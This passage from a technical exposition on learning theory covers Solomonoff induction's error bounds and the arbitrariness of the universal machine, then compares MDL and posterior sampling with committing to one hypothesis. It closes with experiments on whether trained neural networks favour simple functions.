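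It is hard to say formally what is wrong with these machines, though they look contrived. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a string that starts with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that switches to ones after the tenth digit, but the reverse is true on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations. A learner using that machine would predict that the next digit is a 1.

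Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to remove the arbitrary choice of universal machine by letting the machines emulate one another at random. Unnatural machines should be hard to emulate, so the process should rarely visit them, and the long-run share of time spent on each machine would measure how natural it is. Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists over all machines. Another proposal requires short interpreters to and from a reference machine, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests instead that people agree on one minimal machine by convention and count interpreters for their preferred languages as part of their background information. This would keep the hidden constants small, but it relies on agreement rather than on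 a proof that the machine is the right one.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulates. But a mistake bound also counts the errors made before the predictions converge. Neth also points out that the convergence result applies to ideal priors that no computer can calculate, and that computable approximations to them do not always converge. A usable learner therefore has no general guarantee that the choice of machine will eventually stop mattering.

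Approximation can also greatly magnify the effect of the choice of machine. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor whose average loss under one machine's prior is within η bits of the ideal. If the test cases instead follow another machine's prior, the paper's bound on the average extra error is proportional to c + 4^c × η, where c is the largest difference between the two machines' description lengths. With c = 20 and η equal to a thousandth of a bit, the second term is about a billion.

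## Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error

The hypotheses so far each give one definite label on every trial, but some processes involve chance. Suppose 70% of an organisation's reviewers would approve a certain kind of request, and a randomly chosen reviewer handles each one. The most accurate hypothesis then gives approval a probability of 0.7. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a way to predict such processes in the 1960s. In 1978 he proved that the description length of the process that generates the data limits the total error in the predicted probabilities.

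### The universal mixture

A hypothesis ν now gives each finite string x of 0s and 1s a probability ν(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum of these probabilities:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^-K(ν).

After seeing x, the mixture assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to the next symbol being 1. This is equivalent to multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to each new symbol. If one hypothesis gave the symbol probability 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the first hypothesis's weight grows ninefold relative to the second's. A hypothesis that gave the symbol probability 0 loses all its weight, as it does in the weighted vote.

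The sum runs over the lower-semicomputable semimeasures, a larger class than the computable hypotheses, because no program can list exactly the computable ones. A hypothesis ν is lower-semicomputable if a program can produce estimates of ν(x) that rise towards the true value, though it may be unable to compute how close they are. In a semimeasure, ν(x0) and ν(x1) may add up to less than ν(x), which allows for programs that stop producing output after x. A program can list this whole class, and the mixture is itself a member.

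The mixture can also be described more simply as M(x), the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its program is an endless series of coin flips. The flips match a given L-bit program with probability 2^-L, so short programs contribute most. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, so switching between them changes the error bounds by at most a constant.

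### Sequences that follow a fixed rule

Suppose a program generates the sequence. Then one hypothesis, which has a K-bit description, gives the sequence probability 1. That hypothesis alone contributes w = 2^-K to the sum, so the mixture gives the first n symbols a probability of at least w for every n.

This probability is also the product p1 × p2 × … × pn, where pt is the probability that the mixture gave to the symbol that came at step t. The error at step t is 1 − pt. Since 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p),

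Σ (1 − pt) ≤ Σ ln(1/pt) = ln(1/(p1 p2 … pn)) ≤ ln(1/w) = K ln 2.

For a 20-bit rule, the errors sum to at most 13.9 over the infinite sequence. Posterior sampling has the same limit, because it outputs each symbol with the mixture's probability and is therefore wrong with probability 1 − pt.

A predictor that always picks the more likely symbol is wrong only when pt is at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore at least halves the product, as in the argument for the weighted vote, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes.

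The proof requires only that the mixture assign every string at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns it. Any positive weights ensure this and give a limit of ln(1/w). Sterkenburg (2026) therefore argues in *Solomonoff induction* that it is unclear what a preference for simplicity adds to the explanation of why the mixture predicts well.

Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that no weighting a program can approximate from below improves on 2^-K by more than a constant number of bits for any hypothesis. The constant is roughly the description length of that weighting. If a designer's weighting takes 300 bits to describe, it can lower the mistake bound for any target by only about 300. To make a 5,000-bit target learnable within 1,000 mistakes, the designer would have to put about 4,000 bits of information into the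 weights.

### Sequences that are partly random

When the true process μ is random, even a predictor that uses μ's own probabilities makes mistakes, often infinitely many. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem instead bounds the gap between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. Let yt be the true probability that the symbol at step t is a 1, given the symbols before it, and let zt be the mixture's probability. Then the expected value of Σ (yt − zt)², summed over all steps, is at most ½ ln(1/w), where w is the weight of μ in the mixture. If w = 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of μ in bits, the bound equals ½ K ln 2.

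The proof uses relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a single step, it is

d = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

1. The ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) for a whole string is the product of the ratios for its individual symbols, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. Averaging over sequences drawn from μ gives the chain rule: the expected sum of the one-step relative entropies equals the expected value of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)).
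2. Since ξ(x) is at least w μ(x), this ratio is never more than 1/w. The expected sum is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long the string.
3. For any y and z, 2(y − z)² is at most d. With y = 0.5 and z = 0.9, for instance, the two sides are 0.32 and 0.51. The expected sum of (yt − zt)² is therefore at most half of ln(1/w).

The constant depends on how one measures the distance. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, counts the squared gap for one symbol, which gives ½ K ln 2, or 6.9 for a 20-bit process. Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, extends the theorem to larger alphabets and adds up the squared gaps for all the symbols. With two symbols the gaps are equal, so the total doubles and the limit is K ln 2, or 13.9. (Solomonoff rescales the mixture's two probabilities so that they sum to 1. Peter Gács proved that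 the theorem also holds without rescaling, but with a larger constant.)

A limit on the sum also limits how often the mixture can be far off. Hutter notes in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that if the expected sum is at most c, the expected number of steps with a gap above ε is at most c/ε². For a 20-bit process, the mixture's probability is off by more than 0.1 on at most 693 steps on average, and the chance of more than 69,315 such steps is below 1%.

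### Extra errors compared with an informed predictor

Solomonoff's theorem doesn't determine how many wrong predictions the mixture makes. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter points out that the theorem would allow the mixture an error probability of about 1/n at step n where an informed predictor, which knows μ, has one of about 1/n². The squared gaps and the informed predictor's error probabilities would both have finite sums, but the mixture's error probabilities would sum to infinity.

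Hutter's own bound rules this out. Suppose both predictors always pick the symbol they consider likelier, and the informed one makes E errors on average in the first n steps. The mixture's expected number of extra errors is then at most

H + √(4EH + H²), where H ≤ K ln 2.

If the informed predictor never makes a mistake, this gives 2K ln 2, or about 1.39K, which is slightly weaker than the limit of K from the halving argument.

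The square root arises because, when 0 and 1 are almost equally likely, the mixture can predict the less likely one many times while adding few expected errors each time. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is always 0.5 + δ. Whenever the mixture puts it below one half, it predicts 0, which adds 2δ to the expected number of errors. Its estimate is then off by more than δ, so by step 3 of the proof, each such step contributes at least 2δ² to the relative entropy. Since the total is at most H, this can happen on about H/(2δ²) steps, giving H/δ extra errors. A smaller δ allows more extra errors, but they take more steps to accumulate. Over n steps, the worst δ is about √(H/2n), which gives √(2nH) extra errors. The informed predictor is wrong on nearly half of the steps, so n is about 2E, and the extra errors come to about 2√(EH). This matches the main term of the bound when E is large.

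For example, suppose the informed predictor is wrong 10% of the time. The bound gives these limits on the expected number of extra errors:

| Trials | Informed predictor's errors | Extra errors, 20-bit process | Extra errors, 5,000-bit process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 8,552 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,369 | 40,860 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 23,562 | 375,812 |

For the 20-bit process, the bound on extra errors falls from 25% of the informed predictor's errors at 10,000 trials to 0.24% at 100 million. For the 5,000-bit process, the bound is useless at 10,000 trials because it allows more errors than random guessing would make, but by 100 million trials it limits the extra errors to 3.8%.

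Random noise is therefore much less harmful than an adversary's wrong labels, each of which can cause a deterministic learner to make two mistakes. The noise follows a distribution that is one of the hypotheses, so the mixture learns that distribution.

Noise also widens the gap in error rate between picking the likelier symbol and drawing one at random from the predicted probabilities. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.9, an informed predictor that always predicts 1 is wrong 10% of the time. One that predicts 1 with probability 0.9 is wrong 18% of the time, and a mixture that draws its predictions this way approaches the same rate.

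### Predicting labels but not instances

An assistant has to predict the right response to a request, but not which request comes next. We could write requests and responses alternately as one sequence and apply Solomonoff's theorem to it, but K would then include the complexity of whatever produces the requests. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is fairly simple, but any realistic distribution over films is very complex.

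Solomonoff avoids this problem by using hypotheses that take the questions as given and assign probabilities only to the answers. The expected sum of squared gaps is then at most k ln 2, where k is the description length of the answering process alone. This bound rises when the questions cover a wider range of subjects. If a system has learned to answer questions about algebra and someone starts asking about linguistics, k becomes the length of a description that covers both subjects, so the bound allows further errors.

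Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that if the ordinary mixture is run on the combined sequence of instances and labels, its summed error on the labels grows without limit for some sequences of instances, even if the correct label is always 0. The error on each label still tends to zero, but too slowly for the sum to be finite. Their results also imply that a predictor that picks the likelier label makes a finite number of mistakes if the labelling rule runs within a fixed time limit, though their bound on that number grows slightly faster than k². A mixture that takes the instances as given has a summed error of at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

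### When the errors come

As with the earlier mistake bounds, a limit on the total doesn't say when the errors will stop. A program that prints 10^100 1s and then switches to 0s is short, so the limit for its output is low, but the error at the switch still comes after 10^100 steps. (*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* bounds the errors still to come given the data so far.)

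The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is accurate. Rathmanner and Hutter separately estimate that after n 1s in a row, the mixture assigns a probability of about 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor, to the next symbol being a 0. A typical 100-digit n takes at least 332 bits to describe, so the probability of a 0 is around 2^-332 or less. But 10^100 has a very short description, so a 0 is assigned a far higher probability after 10^100 1s. The probability of another 1 therefore doesn't rise steadily as the record gets longer, but drops at points where a simple rule could switch to a 0.

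### Why no program can match the mixture

No computable predictor has a finite error bound for every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument for this that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, a program can run it at each step and output the opposite of what it predicts. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor is wrong at every step.

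This sequence isn't much more complex than the predictor. If the predictor is a 10,000-bit program, the sequence has a description only slightly longer than 10,000 bits. The ideal mixture would make little more than 10,000 mistakes on it, while the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

The mixture therefore can't be computable. A program can approximate ξ(x) from below, but a prediction is the ratio of two such values, and both estimates keep rising as the program runs. The estimated prediction can move up or down before it settles, so there is no way to tell how close it is to its final value. Sterkenburg notes that anyone using the estimates has to stop the program at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

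### Computable versions

A computable learner can keep the full bound if it considers fewer hypotheses. Hutter's proofs work for any finite or countable class, such as machines with a fixed number of internal states. Another option is to include every program up to a certain length but give each one limited time per prediction. The bound is still ln(1/w) for any target that one of these programs computes in time, but the target's description may be longer than K because its shortest program may be too slow. Putnam's argument still produces a sequence that defeats this learner, but no program in the class can generate that sequence within the time limit.

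If the true process isn't in the class, a close substitute may be. Hutter shows that the limit on total relative entropy then rises from ln(1/w) to ln(1/w) + c, where w is the substitute's weight and c is its total relative entropy from the truth over all steps. A substitute with a relative entropy of 0.001 at each step adds 1,000 to the limit over a million steps, so small, persistent inaccuracies can raise the limit more than a long description does.

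A learner can also keep all the hypotheses and only approximate the mixture's predictions, which is closer to what happens when developers train a neural network to predict sequences from many sources. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose average loss on sequences drawn from the mixture is within η bits of the ideal. For a process with weight w, they bound the predictor's expected sum of squared gaps, counting both symbols, by about 1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w). If η is 0.001 bits, the bound is about 12 for a 10-bit process, 1,172 for a 20-bit process and 1.2 billion for a 40-bit process. The exact mixture's limits are 6.9, 13.9 and 27.7.

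The term η/w can't be removed in general. Suppose the mixture gives an opening string a very small probability q, and the predictor is altered to give both symbols a probability of one half for the next N steps after that string. This adds at most qN bits to the average loss, because the mixture gives the string probability q. But if the true process always begins with that string, the predictor makes all N of the altered predictions. If that process is also deterministic and q is close to its weight w, a loss of η bits allows about η/w altered predictions.

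Such a predictor has to be inaccurate exactly where accuracy matters most, and Li and Teng don't show that training produces one. When they average over processes, each drawn according to its weight, the extra error is only of order η. A predictor can therefore score almost perfectly on average and still have no useful error bound for a particular complex target. They suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations, and that it gives developers a reason to add training data for important but uncommon tasks.

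## Voting among hypotheses compared with committing to one

A weighted vote and Solomonoff's mixture both combine the predictions of every surviving hypothesis on each trial. A developer normally deploys one trained model, which amounts to a single hypothesis. The closest idealised counterpart is the simplest-consistent learner, which predicts with the highest-prior hypothesis consistent with all the labels so far. It can use the same prior as the vote, but its mistake bound is exponentially larger.

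No label refutes the target, so this learner follows another hypothesis only if that hypothesis has at least the target's weight, w. The weights sum to at most 1, so at most 1/w − 1 other hypotheses can have that much weight. Each mistake refutes the hypothesis in use, so the learner makes at most 1/w − 1 mistakes, or 2^K − 1 for a target with a K-bit description. For a 20-bit target, the limit is 1,048,575 mistakes, compared with 20 for the vote. For a 5,000-bit target, this learner's limit has 1,506 digits.

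### An example with 1,024 hypotheses

Suppose a class contains the target and 1,023 rival hypotheses, all with almost the same prior weight. The weights decrease very slightly from rival 1 to rival 1,023, and the target has the lowest weight. Each trial presents a new instance, and rival k differs from the target only on trial k.

The simplest-consistent learner starts with rival 1, which is wrong on trial 1, and then moves to rival 2, which is wrong on trial 2. It goes through all 1,023 rivals this way, making a mistake on every trial before it reaches the target.

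The weighted vote makes one mistake, on the last trial. On each trial k, rival k is the only surviving hypothesis that is wrong, and on every earlier trial the others outvote it. On the last trial, only rival 1,023 and the target remain, and the rival has slightly more weight.

Posterior sampling falls in between. On trial k, 1,025 − k hypotheses survive and one of them predicts wrongly, so the chance of a mistake rises from 1/1,024 on the first trial to 1/2 on the last. The expected total is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,024, or about 6.5, just under the ln(1/w) bound of about 6.9. Drawing three hypotheses independently on each trial and following the majority reduces the average to about 1.5 mistakes.

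The simplest-consistent learner does so badly because the rivals fail in the order it tries them. If the target were slightly heavier than the rivals, the learner would make no mistakes. If the learner broke the near-ties by shuffling the hypotheses once at the start, it would make 6.5 mistakes on average, the same as posterior sampling. So a learner can commit to one hypothesis at a time and still do well, as long as its order of preference doesn't match the order of the trials.

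The result also depends on how much each label rules out. In the class of all 1,024 ways to label ten instances, each new label rules out half of the surviving hypotheses, so a learner that follows any consistent hypothesis makes at most 10 mistakes, the same limit as for voting. Such a learner can come close to the exponential bound only if many rivals are about as simple as the target and correcting one leaves most of the others consistent with the labels.

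The choice of description language affects a learner that commits to the simplest consistent hypothesis far more than one that votes. If a different language adds c bits to the target's description, the mistake bound for voting rises by c, while the bound for committing is multiplied by 2^c. Kolmogorov considered differences of a few hundred bits normal between reasonable machines, and a difference that large makes the bound for committing meaningless.

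### Minimum description length prediction

When hypotheses give probabilities, a single observation may not refute any of them, so the learner has to weigh simplicity against fit. Minimum description length (MDL) prediction chooses the hypothesis ν that minimises

log2(1/w(ν)) + log2(1/ν(x)),

where x is the data so far. The first term is the length of the hypothesis's description, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. For deterministic hypotheses, the second term is either zero or infinite, which gives the simplest-consistent learner again.

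Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, analyse two ways to predict from this score. Static MDL uses the chosen hypothesis's own probabilities. Dynamic MDL finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible next symbol and compares the scores. They regard the usual way of building a neural network, in which developers train it with a penalty on complexity and then predict with that network alone, as an approximation to static MDL. (Without the penalty, training would choose the network that fits best however complex it was, as Poland and Hutter note in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*.)

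If the true process is in the class with weight w, they prove these limits on the expected sum of squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities, counting all symbols:

| Predictor | Limit | 20-bit process |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled to sum to 1 | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1.05 million |
| Dynamic MDL | 8/w | 8.4 million |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 22 million |

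The 1/w in the second row comes from the rescaling. The best scores for different next symbols can come from different hypotheses, so those scores can add up to more than the score of the data so far. Summed over all strings and steps, the excess is at most 1. But the proof divides each excess by the current score, which may be as low as w times the true probability of the data, so the total can grow by a factor of 1/w.

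Poland and Hutter show that the limits can't be improved in general, apart from the constants. In their example, the true sequence is all 1s, and the i-th rival hypothesis outputs i − 1 ones followed by zeros forever. Each of the N hypotheses has weight 1/N. At each of the first N − 1 steps, a rival with the same score as the target predicts a 0, so dynamic MDL gives each symbol a probability of one half, which adds 1/2 to the sum. With 1,024 hypotheses the total is 511.5, while the mixture's limit is 6.9.

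### When MDL converges quickly

The bound is sharp even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which the true coin is fair, its rivals land heads with probability 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/8, 1/2 + 1/16 and so on, and all the coins have equal weight. With 2^20 coins in the class, the squared gaps between static MDL's predicted probability of one symbol and the true probability have an expected sum of at least 12,482. The same expected sum for the mixture is at most 6.9.

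This is much less serious than it looks. For coins, the expected squared gap after n tosses is at most about K/n, so for a 20-bit coin it is at most about 0.002 after 10,000 tosses. At that rate, the sum would take more than 10^270 tosses to reach 12,482. In the earlier example, the gap doesn't shrink at all until the last rival has failed, because each deterministic rival matches the target perfectly until the step at which it fails. With coins, every toss provides some evidence about every coin.

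For coins, Poland and Hutter also give conditions under which the total error is of order K rather than 2^K. Roughly, other coins whose biases are very close to the true bias must have long descriptions. Coins whose biases are finite binary fractions satisfy this if each description is at least as long as the fraction, and in simulations with such a code the total was at most about K/2. The total is also limited when the class is small, since it is at most of order N + K for N coins. The error depends mainly on how the false hypotheses are arranged and weighted. In the slow example, doubling the true coin's weight relative to the others would not remove the problem.

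More generally, if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, penalizing description length slightly more than standard MDL does is enough to make the error at each step fall quickly. But an assistant has to predict labels from instances, and the instances may come in any order. Poland and Hutter prove that the bounds of order 1/w carry over to that case for every sequence of instances. In the later paper, they leave open whether their proof of fast convergence also carries over.

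A very rich class of hypotheses can also help. When the hypotheses are all the deterministic programs on a universal machine, Poland and Hutter cite a limit on error proportional to the cube of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. The definition of error differs slightly. This limit is far below 2^K for long programs, but the constant can be huge. They also build a universal machine that reserves its N-bit programs for the troublesome coins, and the total error is again of order 2^N when the true coin is fair.

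### Drawing a new hypothesis only after a mistake

Posterior sampling also commits to one hypothesis at a time if it follows the rule that Podnieks and Maass found, and redraws only after a mistake. Littlestone and Warmuth prove by induction that this is safe for equal weights, and the same algebra works for unequal ones. Let W1 be the surviving weight before a label arrives and W2 the surviving weight afterwards, and take any surviving hypothesis of weight v. The learner already held it with probability v/W1. Otherwise, with probability (W1 − W2)/W1, the label refuted the hypothesis in use, and the learner then draws this one with probability v/W2. The total is

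v/W1 + ((W1 − W2)/W1) × (v/W2) = v/W2,

which is exactly the probability that a fresh draw would give. The chance of a mistake on each trial is therefore unchanged, and so is the ln(1/w) bound. In the 1,024-hypothesis example, the learner needs about 7.5 draws on average instead of 1,023.

This looks like retraining a model only when it fails, but the bound requires two things that a developer might not provide.

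First, the new draw has to fit all the labels so far, including those on trials that the learner got right. Maass (1991), in *On-Line Learning with an Oblivious Environment and the Power of Randomization*, stresses that the learner gains information from examples that support its current hypothesis as well as from counterexamples. Suppose the 1,023 instances come round again and again, and the learner records only its failures. Each mistake then removes only the rival in use, and the learner makes 511.5 mistakes on average before it happens to draw the target. If it records every label, the first round eliminates all the rivals and the average is 6.5. (The vote is safer here, since its bound holds even if it learns only from mistakes.)

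Second, the instances must not depend on which hypothesis the learner currently holds. Testers often probe a deployed model privately and report only the cases where it fails. In the example, such reports again lead to 511.5 mistakes on average, because each one removes only one rival. A learner that drew a new hypothesis on every trial would still average 6.5, since testing an earlier draw reveals nothing about the next one. Maass proves that randomised learners keep their advantage when the environment reacts to their past behaviour but can't predict their future moves. A fixed model doesn't meet that condition if testers can query it in advance.

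Maass also applies the method to feed-forward neural networks and shows that a randomised learner can learn any setting of the weights and thresholds with an expected number of mistakes that is polynomial in the number of units. This bound depends on the size of the network, so it is no lower when the target is simple.

### Samples, top hypotheses and local changes

A training procedure has the logarithmic bound if it returns each hypothesis that fits all the data with probability proportional to its prior weight. Retraining from scratch with new random parameters might come close to this, with the random starting point serving as the prior. Even if the probabilities are only approximate, the expected number of mistakes is at most c × ln(1/w), provided the procedure draws afresh on each trial and never returns a hypothesis with more than c times its correct probability.

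Exaggerating the preference for simplicity also raises the mistake limit by only a modest factor. If the procedure samples in proportion to the square of each prior weight, it is still posterior sampling, but with a different prior. The limit at most doubles, from 13.9 to 27.7 mistakes for a 20-bit target. Raising the weights to a power b multiplies the limit by at most b. The procedure becomes one that always picks the top hypothesis only as b goes to infinity, and the guarantee is then the exponential one.

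Fine-tuning usually starts from the current parameters and changes them until the model gets the failed case right, so the next hypothesis depends on the current one as well as on the prior. In the example, if the unrefuted hypothesis nearest to each rival is the next rival, the learner makes all 1,023 mistakes. Giving the target more prior weight won't help unless it changes which hypothesis is nearest. If fixing a new failure can undo an old fix, the learner may alternate between two rivals forever, so there is no finite bound on its mistakes.

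Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2023), in *Simple online learning with consistent oracle*, study how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make when nothing is known about how training chooses among hypotheses that fit. Their learner doesn't know the class and can only request some hypothesis that agrees with the data so far, and an adversary picks which one it gets. If the class has Littlestone dimension d, the best learner that knows the class makes at most d mistakes. Against a learner that doesn't, the adversary can present 2^(d+1) − 1 instances, declare every prediction wrong, and supply any function that fits the labels after each one. Because it supplies fewer than 2^(d+1) functions, they form a class of dimension at most d. A more careful argument raises the number of mistakes to 3^d, or 59,049 for d = 10.

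The learner in this setting may keep all its earlier hypotheses and combine them in any way, so voting alone doesn't restore the logarithmic bound. The paper's algorithm takes a majority vote among hypotheses from earlier rounds, and its guarantee is of order 256^d. Kozachinskiy and Steifer think the algorithm could do much better in practice. Their lower bound relies on an adversary choosing the result of each training run, and posterior sampling rules this out.

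Training only occasionally is generally not enough either. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls in Online and Transductive Online Learning*, consider a learner that knows all the instances in advance and receives the labels one by one. It can run a training routine that returns a hypothesis with the fewest errors on any subset of instances it chooses. Even so, it needs a number of training runs proportional to the number of trials if it is to avoid a mistake bound exponential in d. A developer who retrains only after failures would do far fewer runs than that once failures became rare. For some special classes, randomised algorithms can make a similar number of mistakes with fewer runs.

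Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is a local procedure because it adjusts the current parameters in small steps. The logarithmic bound could still apply approximately if the networks it produces were distributed like samples from a prior, which would need to be tested experimentally.

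## Whether trained neural networks favour short descriptions

Choosing a network's parameters at random also chooses the function it computes, and functions produced by more parameter settings come up more often. Random initialization therefore gives each function a prior probability, which no designer chose. If simple functions have high prior probabilities, and training returns functions that fit the labels roughly in proportion to those probabilities, then training resembles posterior sampling and simple targets need few corrections. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on small networks.

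### What random networks compute

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) estimated these weights for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 output bits, called a truth table, describes a function completely. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them.

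They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. If all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. Instead, the frequencies closely followed a law in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7r). Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and extrapolating to the rarest gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude.

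With these weights, a weighted vote makes at most log2(88.7r) mistakes on the r-th most common function, which is 6 for the first and 26 for the millionth. This is close to Barzdin and Freivalds's bound of about log2 i for the i-th function on a list, where the list here is ordered by how often random networks compute each function. With equal weights, the bound would be 128 for every function.

The common functions were all simple by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns met while reading through a string. A coding argument explains why. Anyone who knows the network's architecture can work out how common each function is and give the common ones short codewords, so a function with probability p needs only about log2(1/p) bits. If the architecture has a short description, a common function must therefore have one too. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound of this kind,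 P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b), where K is the function's estimated complexity and a and b are constants for the network.

But this is an upper limit on a function's weight, and a mistake bound needs a lower limit. The upper limit implies that complex functions have low weights, but simple functions can have low weights too. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) shows that some simple functions are rare in a perceptron, which is a single artificial neuron. For example, a perceptron can't compute "exactly one of the first two inputs is 1" with any parameters. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the functions random sampling produces usually have weights close to the upper limit. A developer doesn't choose a target by random sampling, so the target's weight may be far below that limit.

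### Complex functions are more numerous

Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a mild preference for simplicity isn't enough to outweigh their number. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the preference. They used the same 128-bit truth tables and Lempel-Ziv complexity, but with ten-layer networks whose units apply the tanh function. Giving such a network's random initial weights a wider spread weakens its preference for simple functions.

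For each target function, 1,000 networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every training label right, and were then tested on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions fitting the training labels did no better than chance.

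The networks with a spread of 8 still favoured simplicity strongly. Mingard and colleagues estimate from 100 million random settings that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But even for the simplest targets, this gives a mistake limit of about 45. With a spread of 1, the probability of a function of complexity K falls roughly as 2^-K, while the number of such functions grows as 2^K, so every level of complexity is about equally likely.

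The mistake bound can depend heavily on how fast the weights fall with complexity. Suppose there are 2^K functions at each whole-number complexity K from 0 to 127. If the weights are proportional to 2^-K, each level gets 1/128 of the total, and a weighted vote makes at most 27 mistakes on a target of complexity 20. If they are proportional to 2^(−K/2), complex functions have nearly all the weight, and the bound for the same target rises to 75.

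Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. Test error rose with the spread of the initial weights and with the number of layers. These networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so the evidence here is that the results resemble those from the small case.

The preference also depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, usually favour simple functions whatever the size of their initial weights. With other units, the size of the weights affects how complex the trained function is. Developers may not want the strongest possible preference. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) links the preference to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue instead of the feature that matters,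 and searches for units better suited to a given task.

### Compressibility and program length

Lempel-Ziv complexity detects repeated patterns but misses most other regularities. A short program can print a million binary digits of pi, yet a Lempel-Ziv compressor can barely shorten them. A function's measured complexity also depends on the order in which its inputs are listed. In numerical order, the function that copies the last input bit has the truth table 010101…, which compresses well. If we shuffle the inputs, the same function gives a table that looks random.

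Other measures of simplicity differ from program length in other ways. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) studies the proportion of 1s in the truth table, and notes that 010101… is very simple but has the highest possible entropy, because exactly half its entries are 1s. For the image networks, Mingard and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a very similar input with a different label. This measures how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed, which is quite different from program length.

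Valle Pérez and colleagues also compared probability with the length of the shortest logical formula for each function, which is a description length in a fixed language. The two were correlated, so the general finding doesn't depend on file compression. But a 128-bit truth table is too short to test the relation to Kolmogorov complexity precisely, because the complexities that reasonable universal machines assign to the same function can differ by hundreds of bits, more than the whole range of complexities in the experiment. The results support a preference for regular functions, but don't show that a target with a 5,000-bit program has a weight of about 2^-5,000.

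### Gradient descent compared with sampling

Even if the prior favours the target, training might not follow the prior. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, calculates each training step from a small batch of examples. They trained a network a million times to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Each run started from new random parameters, used the same 10,000 images, and stopped when the network labelled all of them correctly. They identified each learned function by its labels on 100 test images, which allow 2^100 possibilities. They then drew a million functions from an estimate of the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that posterior sampling would follow.

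The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. A function's frequencies in the two samples usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the training runs and 1.61% for the Bayesian sample. The researchers also found strong correlations between the two sets of frequencies for other types of network and for clothing images and film reviews.

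If training never returns a function more than ten times as often as posterior sampling would, and developers retrain on every trial, the expected number of mistakes is at most 10 × ln(1/w). The experiment doesn't establish this for rare functions. About 2.3% of the training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the Bayesian draws, and for these the ratio of training frequency to posterior frequency could be much higher. If a deviation of that size persisted, it could add as many as 2.3 mistakes per hundred trials, so no fixed limit would hold. The Bayesian estimate also treats the network as infinitely wide.

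A more direct approach is to draw random parameters until a network fits all the training labels, then compare it with one trained by gradient descent. This "guess and check" procedure is exactly posterior sampling, but extremely slow. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes conflicting results from such comparisons. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and found that guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used much more data and estimated the outcome of random sampling with methods from physics. In many of their models, random sampling did as well as gradient descent or better.

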